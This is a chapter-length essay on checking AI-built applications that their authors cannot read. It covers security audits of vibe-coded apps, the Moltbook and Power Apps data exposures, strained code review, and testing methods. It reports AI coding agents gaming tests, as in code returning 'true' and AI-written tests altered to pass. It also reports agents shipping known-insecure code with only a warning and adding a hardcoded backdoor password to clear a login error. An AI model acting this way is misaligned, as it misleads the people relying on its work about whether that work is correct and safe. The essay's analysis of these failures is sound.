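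Some faults appeared only after a later change. In an application for scheduling workshop speakers, an early prompt limited each speaker to one time slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers per slot, and all three systems then dropped the earlier rule. An author who had tested the rule only before the second prompt would have missed this.

A patient author can find faults like these without reading any code, as the Mancases did when they found a monastery trip that could take place in the year 1. Security faults are harder to find because the program may work correctly for its intended users and still let other people do things they shouldn't.

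Broken access control is the most common example. It means that a program lets people see or change things they have no right to. Suppose a future version of the school-trips app let parents log in and see what they owe. A mother clicks on her son's name, and her browser asks the server for the page `/students/17`. The server then follows these steps:

```
find student 17
send the record
```

She sees her son's record, and it is correct. Every other parent who logs in and clicks on their own child's name also sees the right record. But if she changes the 17 in the address to 18, the server sends her another child's record, because it never checks who is asking. The correct version has one more step:

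```
find the requested student
if the logged-in user is not this student's parent, refuse
send the record
```

The check has to happen on the server. Removing the other children's names from her screen would not fix the problem, because anyone with a little technical knowledge can send the server a request without using the screen.

The author could find this fault by changing the student number in the address, but she would have to know that such faults exist and try something that no ordinary user has a reason to do. In many applications the number wouldn't appear in the address, and she would need special tools to change it.

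Seeing an application work on screen is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which AI models write the server side of applications. About half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack. The paper also cites an experiment in which participants who used an AI assistant for security-related tasks wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure.

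That experiment was about getting help with programming tasks, so it may not apply to someone who delegates the whole job. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, expect people with little programming knowledge to struggle to identify vulnerabilities in what they build, while experienced developers may be able to inspect the code. This is very plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving non-programmers an application with a known security hole and counting how many find it. Fawzy and colleagues also point out that no study has compared how far people at different levels of experience overestimate the quality of AI-written code.

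### An audit of 200 deployed applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides better evidence on how often these holes exist. Deng, Fan and Meng searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, two popular AI tools for building software. They kept those in which AI had written at least 90% of the lines and made at least 90% of the recorded changes, including the first. That left 9,041 applications, of which 984 were publicly accessible web applications. They audited 200 of these, chosen at random.

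Two AI agents each audited every application with two different sets of security instructions, producing 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities, most of which were duplicates or wrong. Merging the duplicates and removing faults that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced each one through the code and tried to trigger it harmlessly on the live site, which left 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers examined each of those separately and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

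Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these vulnerabilities. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. The largest category was broken access control, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. The next two were injection and failures to confirm who a user is. In an injection attack, the attacker enters text that the program executes as a command or as part of a web page.

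The validation strengthens this study because automated security tools are known for false alarms. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's results and found nothing the audit had missed.

The 91.0% figure is less certain outside the sample. Sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the sample came from projects whose code is public, and the study didn't establish who had made them. Experienced programmers in a hurry may have made some of them, so the figure isn't a failure rate for people who can't code. An online application may also have no users or valuable data, in which case even a critical vulnerability does little harm. But at least one of the applications, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information and could have let an attacker take complete control of its server.

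Deng and colleagues also examined the code and history behind each vulnerability to work out how it arose. They sorted the causes into three classes:

| Class | How the vulnerability arises | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge defects | The AI, the user or both fail to recognize a security requirement | 752 (63.4%) |
| Objective defects | Getting the application to work takes priority over security | 274 (23.1%) |
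| Memory defects | A security measure is missing from some parts of the program, or a postponed task stays undone | 160 (13.5%) |

Most of the knowledge defects were rules that nobody had stated, such as checking on the server whether a user may see a record. These made up 55.5% of all the vulnerabilities. They resemble the missing rule about a trip's year in the Bucharest specification, but a teacher can be expected to know how school trips work, not how servers should handle requests. Another 72 vulnerabilities arose because the application depended on a step that the user didn't know about. In one case, an application saved backups of its database, and the user published them along with the code, exposing people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

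Objective defects often arise when the AI tries to fix a problem for the author. In one application, the AI got around an error in the login system by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code. An author who sees the error disappear would reasonably think the repair worked.

A typical memory defect is a task that the AI marks as unfinished and never returns to. In one application, the sign-in code looked up the user's email address and let them in, and a comment in the code marked the password check as something to add later. Anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. The author would not have noticed the fault when signing in with her own password, but one attempt with a wrong password would have revealed it.

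The researchers then tested how reliably these faults come back. For each of 70 vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the fault appeared and asked an AI agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions. The agent reintroduced the vulnerability in 434 of the 1,680 runs (25.8%). Sometimes the same request, under identical conditions, produced secure code in one run and insecure code in another. So even if a colleague's prompt produced a safe tool, the same prompt may produce an unsafe one next time.

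In 90 of the 434 failures, the agent acknowledged the risk in its own record of its work but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. A programmer reading the code might act on such a comment, but an author who never opens the code won't see it. If the warning appears in the chat, she has to decide how serious it is with little to go on except that the application seems to work.

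### Moltbook and Power Apps

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became briefly famous in early 2026. Its founder wrote about it on X, "I didn't write a single line of code." In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes how its researchers looked around the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way into its entire database.

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. The site's code, which every visitor's browser received, included a key to that database. This is normal, and the key is safe to publish if the database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of each table a user may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so anyone with the key had administrator powers.

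The database contained 1.5 million tokens that would let someone take over the agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses, and thousands of private messages. Some messages included credentials for other services, such as OpenAI API keys. Visitors could also change the site's content, and Wiz edited a post to prove it.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and the first fix followed at 23:29. It protected three tables but left others open. A second fix covered the private messages. Wiz then discovered that strangers could still edit posts, and after a third fix it found more exposed tables. The last fix came at 01:00. A founder who judged the repairs by looking at the site could easily have stopped after the first one, but Moltbook's founder had outside experts telling him what was still open.

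Competent developers can also miss a mistake like Moltbook's, judging by a similar exposure five years earlier that had nothing to do with AI-written code. Ries (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk*, is therefore too generous in saying that any competent developer would have caught it. In the earlier case, organizations had used Power Apps, Microsoft's low-code platform, to build public websites for things like vaccination appointments. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports that the company's researchers found personal data open to anyone on many of these sites. They notified 47 organizations, including American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself, about a total of 38 million records.

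The sites displayed data in lists, which took it from tables. An author could restrict who saw a table, but a list ignored those restrictions unless the author also turned on a separate setting for the list, which was off by default. If that setting was off and the author had turned on a feature that let other programs fetch the data, anyone could download the whole list. Microsoft's documentation explained and warned about this, but several government bodies told UpGuard that their security reviews of their sites had not found the problem.

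The exposures didn't necessarily lead to theft. Indiana's site exposed the data of about 750,000 people, and the access logs showed that only UpGuard had downloaded it. Indiana had to get those logs from Microsoft because customers couldn't access them directly.

When UpGuard reported the problem, Microsoft at first closed the case, saying the software was working as designed. It later changed the default so that new sites would enforce the restrictions. This helped, but it didn't end the exposures. *Microsoft Power Pages* (Costello, 2024) describes sensitive data leaking from the platform's successor because organizations had given anonymous visitors too many permissions. A safe default can't protect people who change the setting without understanding what it does.

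Secure defaults may also protect AI-written applications less than they protected Power Apps sites. A single setting caused the problem on all the Power Apps sites, so Microsoft could prevent it on every new site by changing the default. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, only one of the 339 access control vulnerabilities was in an application's configuration. Most were in the server code, where each application has its own checks and any of them can be missing.

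### Comparisons with human-written code

The 91.0% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many human-written applications would fail the same audit, and Deng and colleagues did not audit any. They quote figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks software security, which put broken access control at 3.74% of applications, compared with 64% in their own sample. They caution against comparing the two directly because the data and methods are so different. Four AI audits followed by human review would probably also find many faults in small websites written by hand.

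The largest direct comparison of human and AI code, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), covers functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of a program. It compared 787,562 functions that people had written for public projects with versions that three families of AI models wrote from a description of each function. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security problems, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers have to manage the computer's memory themselves, the human versions had more of the severe problems.

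This is a fair test of who writes the better function, but it leaves out much of what matters here. The researchers counted warnings from automated scanners, and those warnings may be false alarms. Even if a function is flawless, the application around it can fail to check who is calling it. The human code also came from people who could program, whereas a teacher who doesn't use AI will probably use a spreadsheet or paper, unless she knows an experienced programmer who can build her an application. Nobody has compared the security of spreadsheets or paper with that of a vibe-coded app.

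*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in real projects, found that those introduced by AI were about as severe as those introduced by people, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-introduced vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human-introduced ones. This difference might reflect what people use AI to build, since a web application has more code exposed to a network than a desktop program does.

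### Whether newer models do better

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models write more secure code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security checks, with no improvement in newer or larger models. Deng and colleagues had agents running three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rebuild features that had previously contained a vulnerability. The weakest version reintroduced it in 39.5% of runs, the middle one in 25.7% and the strongest in 26.2%. A better model therefore helped up to a point, but asking the middle model for code that was "ready for production" helped more, lowering its rate to 11.0%.

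Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after they finished their main comparison. Its code had security warnings on about a third of 600 tasks. They had chosen tasks that were especially likely to cause problems, so the rate for everyday code is probably lower. Deng's percentages probably also overstate the everyday rate, because every feature in that test had already gone wrong once. These results show that recent models still make such mistakes, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Stronger models have come out since.

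Ries argues that better models could make things worse. As the code improves, people trust it more and review it less, and they go longer without meeting a failure, so they are less prepared when one comes. He offers no data on whether this happens. More faults would remain only if people's detection rate fell enough to outweigh the improvement in the code. If a tool has *f* faults and the author finds a share *d* of them, *f*(1 − *d*) remain. An author who finds half of ten faults leaves five. With a better model that makes only four, she leaves fewer even if she stops checking, but with one that makes eight, she leaves more if she finds less than about 38% of them.

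Ries could be right about the faults an author can see, if models improve slowly and people relax quickly. He is less likely to be right about missing access checks. An author who can't read code and doesn't know how to test for a missing check wouldn't have found it anyway, so relaxing doesn't make her miss more of them, and every such fault that a better model avoids is a gain.

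## When a second person's approval means something

An author who can't read code has little chance of finding a missing access check. A colleague who approves the tool before people start using it will probably miss the problem too if she only clicks through the same screens. Her approval may even make things worse if the author relaxes because of it.

An approval means something when the approver is competent to judge the tool, knows what it should do, has enough time to examine it, is independent of its author, and has the power to refuse. Most research relevant to these conditions comes from professional code review, where both people can usually read the code. It shows how approval can fail even in favorable circumstances.

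### Five conditions for a meaningful approval

Competence means knowing both the programming language and the particular system. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken something about how people view their mail almost all the time. The team noticed only after accepting it.

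A reviewer's competence can also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the mental skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier work on automation, so it doesn't show how fast this happens to people who review code. If they are right, though, an engineer who was a good reviewer two years ago may not be one now.

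A reviewer also needs to know what the author wanted, because code is right or wrong only relative to some purpose. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code-review experience whether they would accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For a rewrite that was supposed to leave the program's behavior unchanged, 52.3% said they probably would if a person had written it, but only 19.7% if an AI had. This gap probably overstates the effect of AI authorship, since the question about AI-written changes always came later and asked specifically about explanation from a human. Respondents' most common reason for postponing or skipping an AI-written change was a vague or generic description, which 64.9% selected.

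Authors who can't read code can supply much of this information. Cristina Mancas could have given a reviewer her specification and some trips with known totals. She could not have explained why the code was built that way, but many programmers no longer can either. In Newman's survey, 49% of respondents said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

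Reviewers are often short of time. One of Newman's interviewees complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". In the survey, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

Independence matters because people who worked on a tool together tend to share assumptions about it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyzed public GitHub projects. For 40.1% of the pull requests written by AI agents, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. For accountability, it makes more sense to treat this developer as the author than as a second reader of the agent's code, because they chose the task and want it finished.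 Agarwal and colleagues point out that this choice determines whether AI-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones.

Finally, an approver has to be able to say no. This is harder when an organization rewards people for the number of changes they complete, and one of Newman's interviewees mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs a week". A reviewer who refuses a change then hurts a colleague's performance review. Refusals also have to last, but another interviewee who had blocked a pull request received a very similar one a month later.

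### Who can vouch for what

An approver with plenty of time, information, independence and authority may still lack the competence to judge every aspect of a tool. The table divides the work among five people, with examples based on the school-trips app and the imagined version that parents can log in to. A domain expert knows the work that the tool supports, and a data owner decides who may use a set of records.

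| Person | What they can vouch for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The tool's purpose and the results it should give | The list of debtors should leave out families who have paid |
| Domain expert | Rules and unusual cases | A trip must fall in the class's year or the one after |
| Engineer | Code and security | The server checks who is asking before it sends a student's record |
| Data owner | Who may see or change which data | Which relatives may see a child's record |
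| Manager | How much risk is acceptable | Whether the school can book coaches from the app's totals without a second count |

These judgments depend on each other. Suppose the engineer confirms that the server refuses anyone who isn't registered as the student's parent. The engineer can't learn from the code whether a parent who has lost custody should still have access, so the data owner has to decide that. But the data owner can't tell from the screen whether the server enforces the decision. The head teacher can reasonably accept the remaining risk only after hearing from both of them what it is, because a head teacher who signs alone commits the school to a risk that nobody has estimated.

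One person can sometimes do several of these jobs. Cristina Mancas, for example, was both the author and a domain expert. Combining the two roles saves time but makes the review less independent. Another teacher might have noticed that her specification was missing the rule about a trip's year.

An approval is therefore more useful if it states what the person checked, such as "I compared the totals with three of last year's trips." The next person then knows what still needs checking. "Approved" alone might mean anything from a full security review to a glance at the home page. A small personal tool doesn't need five signatures, but its author should still know which of the five questions nobody has answered.

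### A company where review could not keep up

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers run short of time comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer.

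The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
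|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment ("silent approval") | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of pull requests approved silently stayed at about half in this table, while the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore gave about 2.1 times as many silent approvals on average (3.1 ÷ 1.5). The share with a commented review fell by nearly half, so the number of commented reviews per reviewer barely changed (2.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.1). This fits the direct observation by He and colleagues that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silently approving roughly twice as many as before.

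Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed feedback, and most of the extra work received none. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing to say. But the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers probably didn't examine each one as closely as before.

On the available measures, quality didn't fall. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, called reverts, declined slightly. He and colleagues also found that in the 7 and 14 days after the company accepted an author's AI-written change, the author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code than to submit a new feature.

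This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that the missing comments weren't preventing many failures that people would have noticed quickly. It is weaker evidence that quality held up overall. People can only revert faults they notice, and a missing access check can go unnoticed for years. Even at a stable rate, more changes mean more faults in total. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests overall as before, with 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones.

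These results are even weaker evidence about authors who can't read code. At this company, the author of a quickly approved change could at least read it, an AI reviewer had usually examined it, and experienced engineers were available if it failed. If a school copied only the quick approval, it would have none of these protections. The company was also unusually favorable to AI, with no limit on engineers' spending on AI tools, so other companies may get different results.

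### What reviewers say about the work

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that reviewers elsewhere feel similar pressure. In Rahman's survey, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. In Newman's, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. More than half also agreed that review drained them more than before. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up, although most thought it made their reviews better and faster.

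In Newman's survey, 71% of reviewers also agreed that they now paid more attention to higher-level questions such as a change's design and purpose, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that it solved the right problem. Some welcomed this because AI handled the small mistakes, while others changed only because they no longer had time to read every line. The shift could help authors who can't read code, since they know more about a tool's purpose than about its code. But many security faults are in details that these reviewers may skip.

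Respondents also reported some improvements. 47% said that missing context in descriptions had become less common, while 20% said it had become more common. They also said that authors ignored their comments somewhat less often than before. Newman's interviewees were gloomier, probably because the researchers had chosen most of them for their heavy review loads. The survey has its own bias, since only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and overworked reviewers may have been keener to complain or too busy to respond.

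Respondents could choose the two most helpful ways of coping from those their teams had tried. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own work before asking anyone else to, closely followed by giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. An author who can't read code can explain her intent well, but she can do only part of the review, by testing the tool herself or running an automated review whose findings she may not understand.

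Some of the ways reviewers protect their time could also exclude authors who can't read their code. In Rahman's survey, 41.8% said they required evidence that a known person would maintain the code before they reviewed an AI-written change. Such an author can promise to maintain the tool, but she will need help from the AI or an engineer if it breaks, and a reviewer could reasonably ask which engineer that will be.

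### Whether reviewers get used to approving

People sometimes accept an automated system's output with too little checking, a tendency known as automation bias. After seeing hundreds of AI-written changes work, reviewers may start approving new ones out of habit. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this pattern in the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub.

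The average reviewer approved 30.5% of AI-written pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.6% in the later half. The average number of comments fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and that more approvals would be sensible if the AI tools had improved. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the tools would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely, whereas these reviewers wrote fewer comments. This argument is weak because comments usually point out problems, so better code would get fewer comments even from reviewers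 who read every line. To separate habit from justified trust, someone would have to plant errors in the changes and see whether experienced reviewers catch fewer of them over time.

Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. In their sample, over half of the AI-written pull requests that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen nearly to the level for human-written ones, about 14%. The two findings are compatible because more changes could be getting a review while the average review gets shallower, as long as someone who merely clicks "approve" counts as a reviewer.

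Agarwal and colleagues also analyzed 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads for explanations. Many practitioners believe that AI-written code is hard to review because it looks tidy, and one wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". These are opinions, not measurements, but spreadsheet users also trusted well-formatted spreadsheets more.

### Should people review the code at all?

According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from the security nonprofit OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, require a person to review every change, for reasons of security and responsibility. But a three-person AI team at StrongDM, a company whose software controls who can access other companies' systems, forbids humans to write or review code, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*.

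The team replaced review with a particular kind of testing. Its AI agents had at first cheated on ordinary tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true", which passes a narrow test without doing anything useful. So the team wrote scenarios, which describe a user's whole task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the program's code, much as a teacher keeps exam questions from students. An AI judges how each run of a scenario went, and the team calculates a score it calls satisfaction:

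satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all observed runs

The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive to make thousands of runs an hour possible. It can use these to test failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services.

StrongDM's best argument is that human review is slow and misses a lot, while this kind of testing can exercise a program far more thoroughly than any person could. The evidence on human inspection supports the claim about human review. Lone inspectors in the spreadsheet experiments missed 40% of the errors on average, even without a doubled workload. Monperrus (2026) goes further in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that AI agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people can. Monperrus would keep human review only for design decisions with lasting effects, security-critical code in regulated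 systems, and changes that must meet requirements the agents don't know about.

The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but very effective. But he calls security software the last thing you would expect people to build from unreviewed AI code. He also worries about the cost, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. McCarthy gives no figures on defects or security incidents, so it is hard to judge how well the method works.

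The strongest objection, made in Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), is that the AI that judges the software may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it. Suppose each overlooks a certain kind of requirement 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), but if they always overlook the same things, the figure is 10%, the same as with no judge. Human reviewers also share blind spots, as the groups of spreadsheet inspectors showed, but a person and an AI probably have fewer in common than two copies of the same AI.

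Stanford Law School also warns that when unreviewed software fails, nobody may know why or how to fix it. This is a serious concern for a company that sells security software. A teacher who can't read code is normally in this position already, even if an engineer once approved her app.

Both sides argue mainly about the engineer's job. StrongDM's people decide what the software should do and write the scenarios, so they still make the judgments that belong to an author or a domain expert. Monperrus's exception for requirements the agents don't know about also covers much of what people without programming skills build, such as the school-trips app with its unstated rule.

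StrongDM's method also depends on knowing what to test. To reveal a missing access check, someone has to write a scenario in which a parent asks for another family's record. Security engineers know to do this, but Cristina Mancas probably would not. I think StrongDM may well be right that its own engineers have better things to do than read code, but an author without their training can't safely copy the rule. Requiring a person to review every change isn't safe either if the reviewer only has time to click "approve".

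### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarizes a report by the Financial Times, which obtained an internal email and a briefing for a meeting about the problems. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

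*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to AI from the briefing before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site and acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established.

Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In its own statement, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let an engineer's mistake spread too far. That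 is a generous description of a mistake that began with an AI's advice, although it is fair to say that better safeguards would have limited the damage.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the sign-off rule ever existed. Managers may have proposed it and then dropped it, or meant it only for critical systems, which would fit the remark about controlled friction. Many people heard only that the rule existed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents it as fact, and so does Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, though it also includes Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident.

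If Amazon's explanation is correct, a senior engineer's signature might not have prevented that incident. Even a reviewer who was good at reading code could have found the engineer's action reasonable if they didn't know the wiki was out of date. The reported rule would also have sent many changes to a smaller group of senior engineers. Unless Amazon gave them more time to review, many of their signatures would probably have been silent approvals.

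## Ways to check a tool without reading its code

Competent reviewers are scarce, so it helps if authors can resolve some questions themselves before asking for a review. An author who can't read code can still test a tool's answers, set limits on them, study a readable account of what the tool does, or have other software inspect the code. Each method catches only some faults.

Most people do little checking of this kind. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code for scientific work. The most common method, at 52.8%, was to run the code and see that it didn't produce errors. Only 7.5% compared the output with an earlier result, which the paper counts separately from running the code, and 2.8% used a prepared set of tests. Spreadsheet authors seem to have similar habits. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet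 Development* (2008) describes a "sniff test", in which people accept figures that roughly match what they expected, and a tendency to choose tests that their work is likely to pass.

### Tests with known answers

An acceptance test checks that a tool gives a known correct answer for a chosen input. The author picks the input, works out the answer some other way and writes it down before running the tool. This order matters because, as *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) suggests, people who can see a spreadsheet's current values while deciding what they should be are probably more prone to overconfidence.

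A single test can catch a serious error, such as the one in JPMorgan's risk model that halved every result.

Suppose an HR officer asks an AI for a holiday-pay calculator. Her firm's handbook says that a week's holiday pays the average of the employee's last 12 paid weeks, skipping any week without pay. Someone with fewer than 12 paid weeks gets the average of the weeks they have. The AI's code instead adds up the last 12 calendar weeks and divides by 12. She can't see this in the code, but she can run these tests:

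| Kind of input | Employee's pay | Correct holiday pay for a week | Tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | £600 in each of the last 12 weeks | £600 | £600 |
| Ordinary | Six weeks at £500, then six at £700 | £600 | £600 |
| Boundary | Started 12 weeks ago, £600 a week | £600 | £600 |
| Boundary | Started 11 weeks ago, £600 a week | £600 | **£550** |
| Boundary | £600 a week, but two of the last 12 weeks unpaid | £600 | **£500** |
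| Impossible | −£600 in one week | Refuse the entry | Refuses the entry |

Boundary inputs lie where a rule starts or stops applying, and in this example they reveal the fault that the ordinary inputs miss. Very simple numbers would have missed it too. If she set every week's pay to £1, the faulty calculator would correctly return £1. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) likewise notes that trivial inputs can expose certain errors in AI-made spreadsheets but can't verify accuracy.

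Writing down the expected answers can also expose gaps in the rule. An employee who asks for holiday on their first day has no paid weeks to average, and the handbook doesn't cover that. The HR officer would discover this before she ran the tool.

She can report that an employee with two unpaid weeks gets £500 instead of £600 without knowing why the tool is wrong. After the AI repairs the tool, she should run all six tests again, since a repair can break something that worked before.

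*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) warns that when AI models write the tests too, they often change a test so that it passes, or write "paper tests" that use invented data and check nothing. It does recommend asking AI for boundary cases, which seems safe if the tool's author works out the expected results herself. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) argues that tests should compare results with a truth "that the code author cannot fake". For the HR officer, the handbook and some old payslips could provide it.

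Suppose employees can log in to see their own holiday pay, but the server sends any employee's record to anyone who requests it by number. All six tests can still pass, because the amounts are right and the HR officer ran the tests from her own account, which is allowed to see every record. Changing the pay figures in the tests would not reveal the fault. She would have to log in as one employee and request another's record, and even if the server refused, she would have tested only one way of requesting it.

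### What a run of passes is worth

If a tool gives a wrong answer in a fraction *p* of cases in real use, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tool that fails 10% of the time has a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of passing 30 tests in a row. A run of 30 passes is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

The usual threshold for this kind of evidence is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

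*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: after *n* representative tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Thirty tests allow a failure rate of up to 10%, and 300 allow up to 1%. A firm that makes 400 holiday payments a year could pass 300 tests and still get about four payments wrong every year.

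The rule applies only to tests that resemble real use, so it doesn't cover the six in the table, which the HR officer picked because they were unusual. But random tests can easily miss a rare kind of case. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) notes that AI can create errors that it repeats consistently. The faulty calculator, for example, underpays every regularly paid employee who has an unpaid week among their last 12. If 2% of payments go to such employees, a random sample of 30 payments will include none of them about 55% of the time (0.98^30). Both random and boundary tests are therefore worth running.

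The count also restarts whenever the AI changes the tool. The rule doesn't cover attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

### Reconciliation with an independent calculation

Working out 300 answers by hand would take a long time, but the firm's payroll records may already contain them. The HR officer can recalculate last year's holiday payments with the new tool and compare the results with the records, which is called reconciliation. She should compare individual payments as well as totals, because an overpayment of £50 and an underpayment of £50 cancel out in the total. A mismatch shows that one of the calculations is wrong, but not which one.

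Reconciliation works only if the two calculations are independent. If she gives the same description to another AI and asks for a second calculator, both might wrongly divide by 12. Old records also can't be used to check a rule that has just changed.

Just counting records can be enough to show that a tool is losing data. When Public Health England lost Covid-19 cases to Excel's row limit, comparing the number of results sent with the number received would have revealed the gap. This check, a form of reconciliation, would have been easier than inspecting the files and would have kept working as they grew. The evidence for reconciliation comes more from examples like this than from controlled trials.

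### Colored cells and limits on values

Researchers began building testing aids for end-user programmers long before AI could write their programs. Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues developed a method for spreadsheets called What You See Is What You Test, which colors cells according to how well their author has tested them. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, which turns purple and eventually blue as the author ticks values she knows are right (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006, *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*).

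The colors show how thoroughly the links between cells have been tested. A link counts as tested once the author has ticked a value it helped to produce. Suppose a formula gives one answer if an order is within budget and another if it isn't. Ticking a correct answer for an over-budget order tests only one half of the formula, so the cell's border turns only partly blue. If the author later edits a formula, the borders of the affected cells become less blue.

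Software authors often run out of inputs to try, so Wilson, Burnett and colleagues added a Help Me Test button that searches for values to exercise an untested link. It found such values in under four seconds about 90% of the time, according to their paper *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*.

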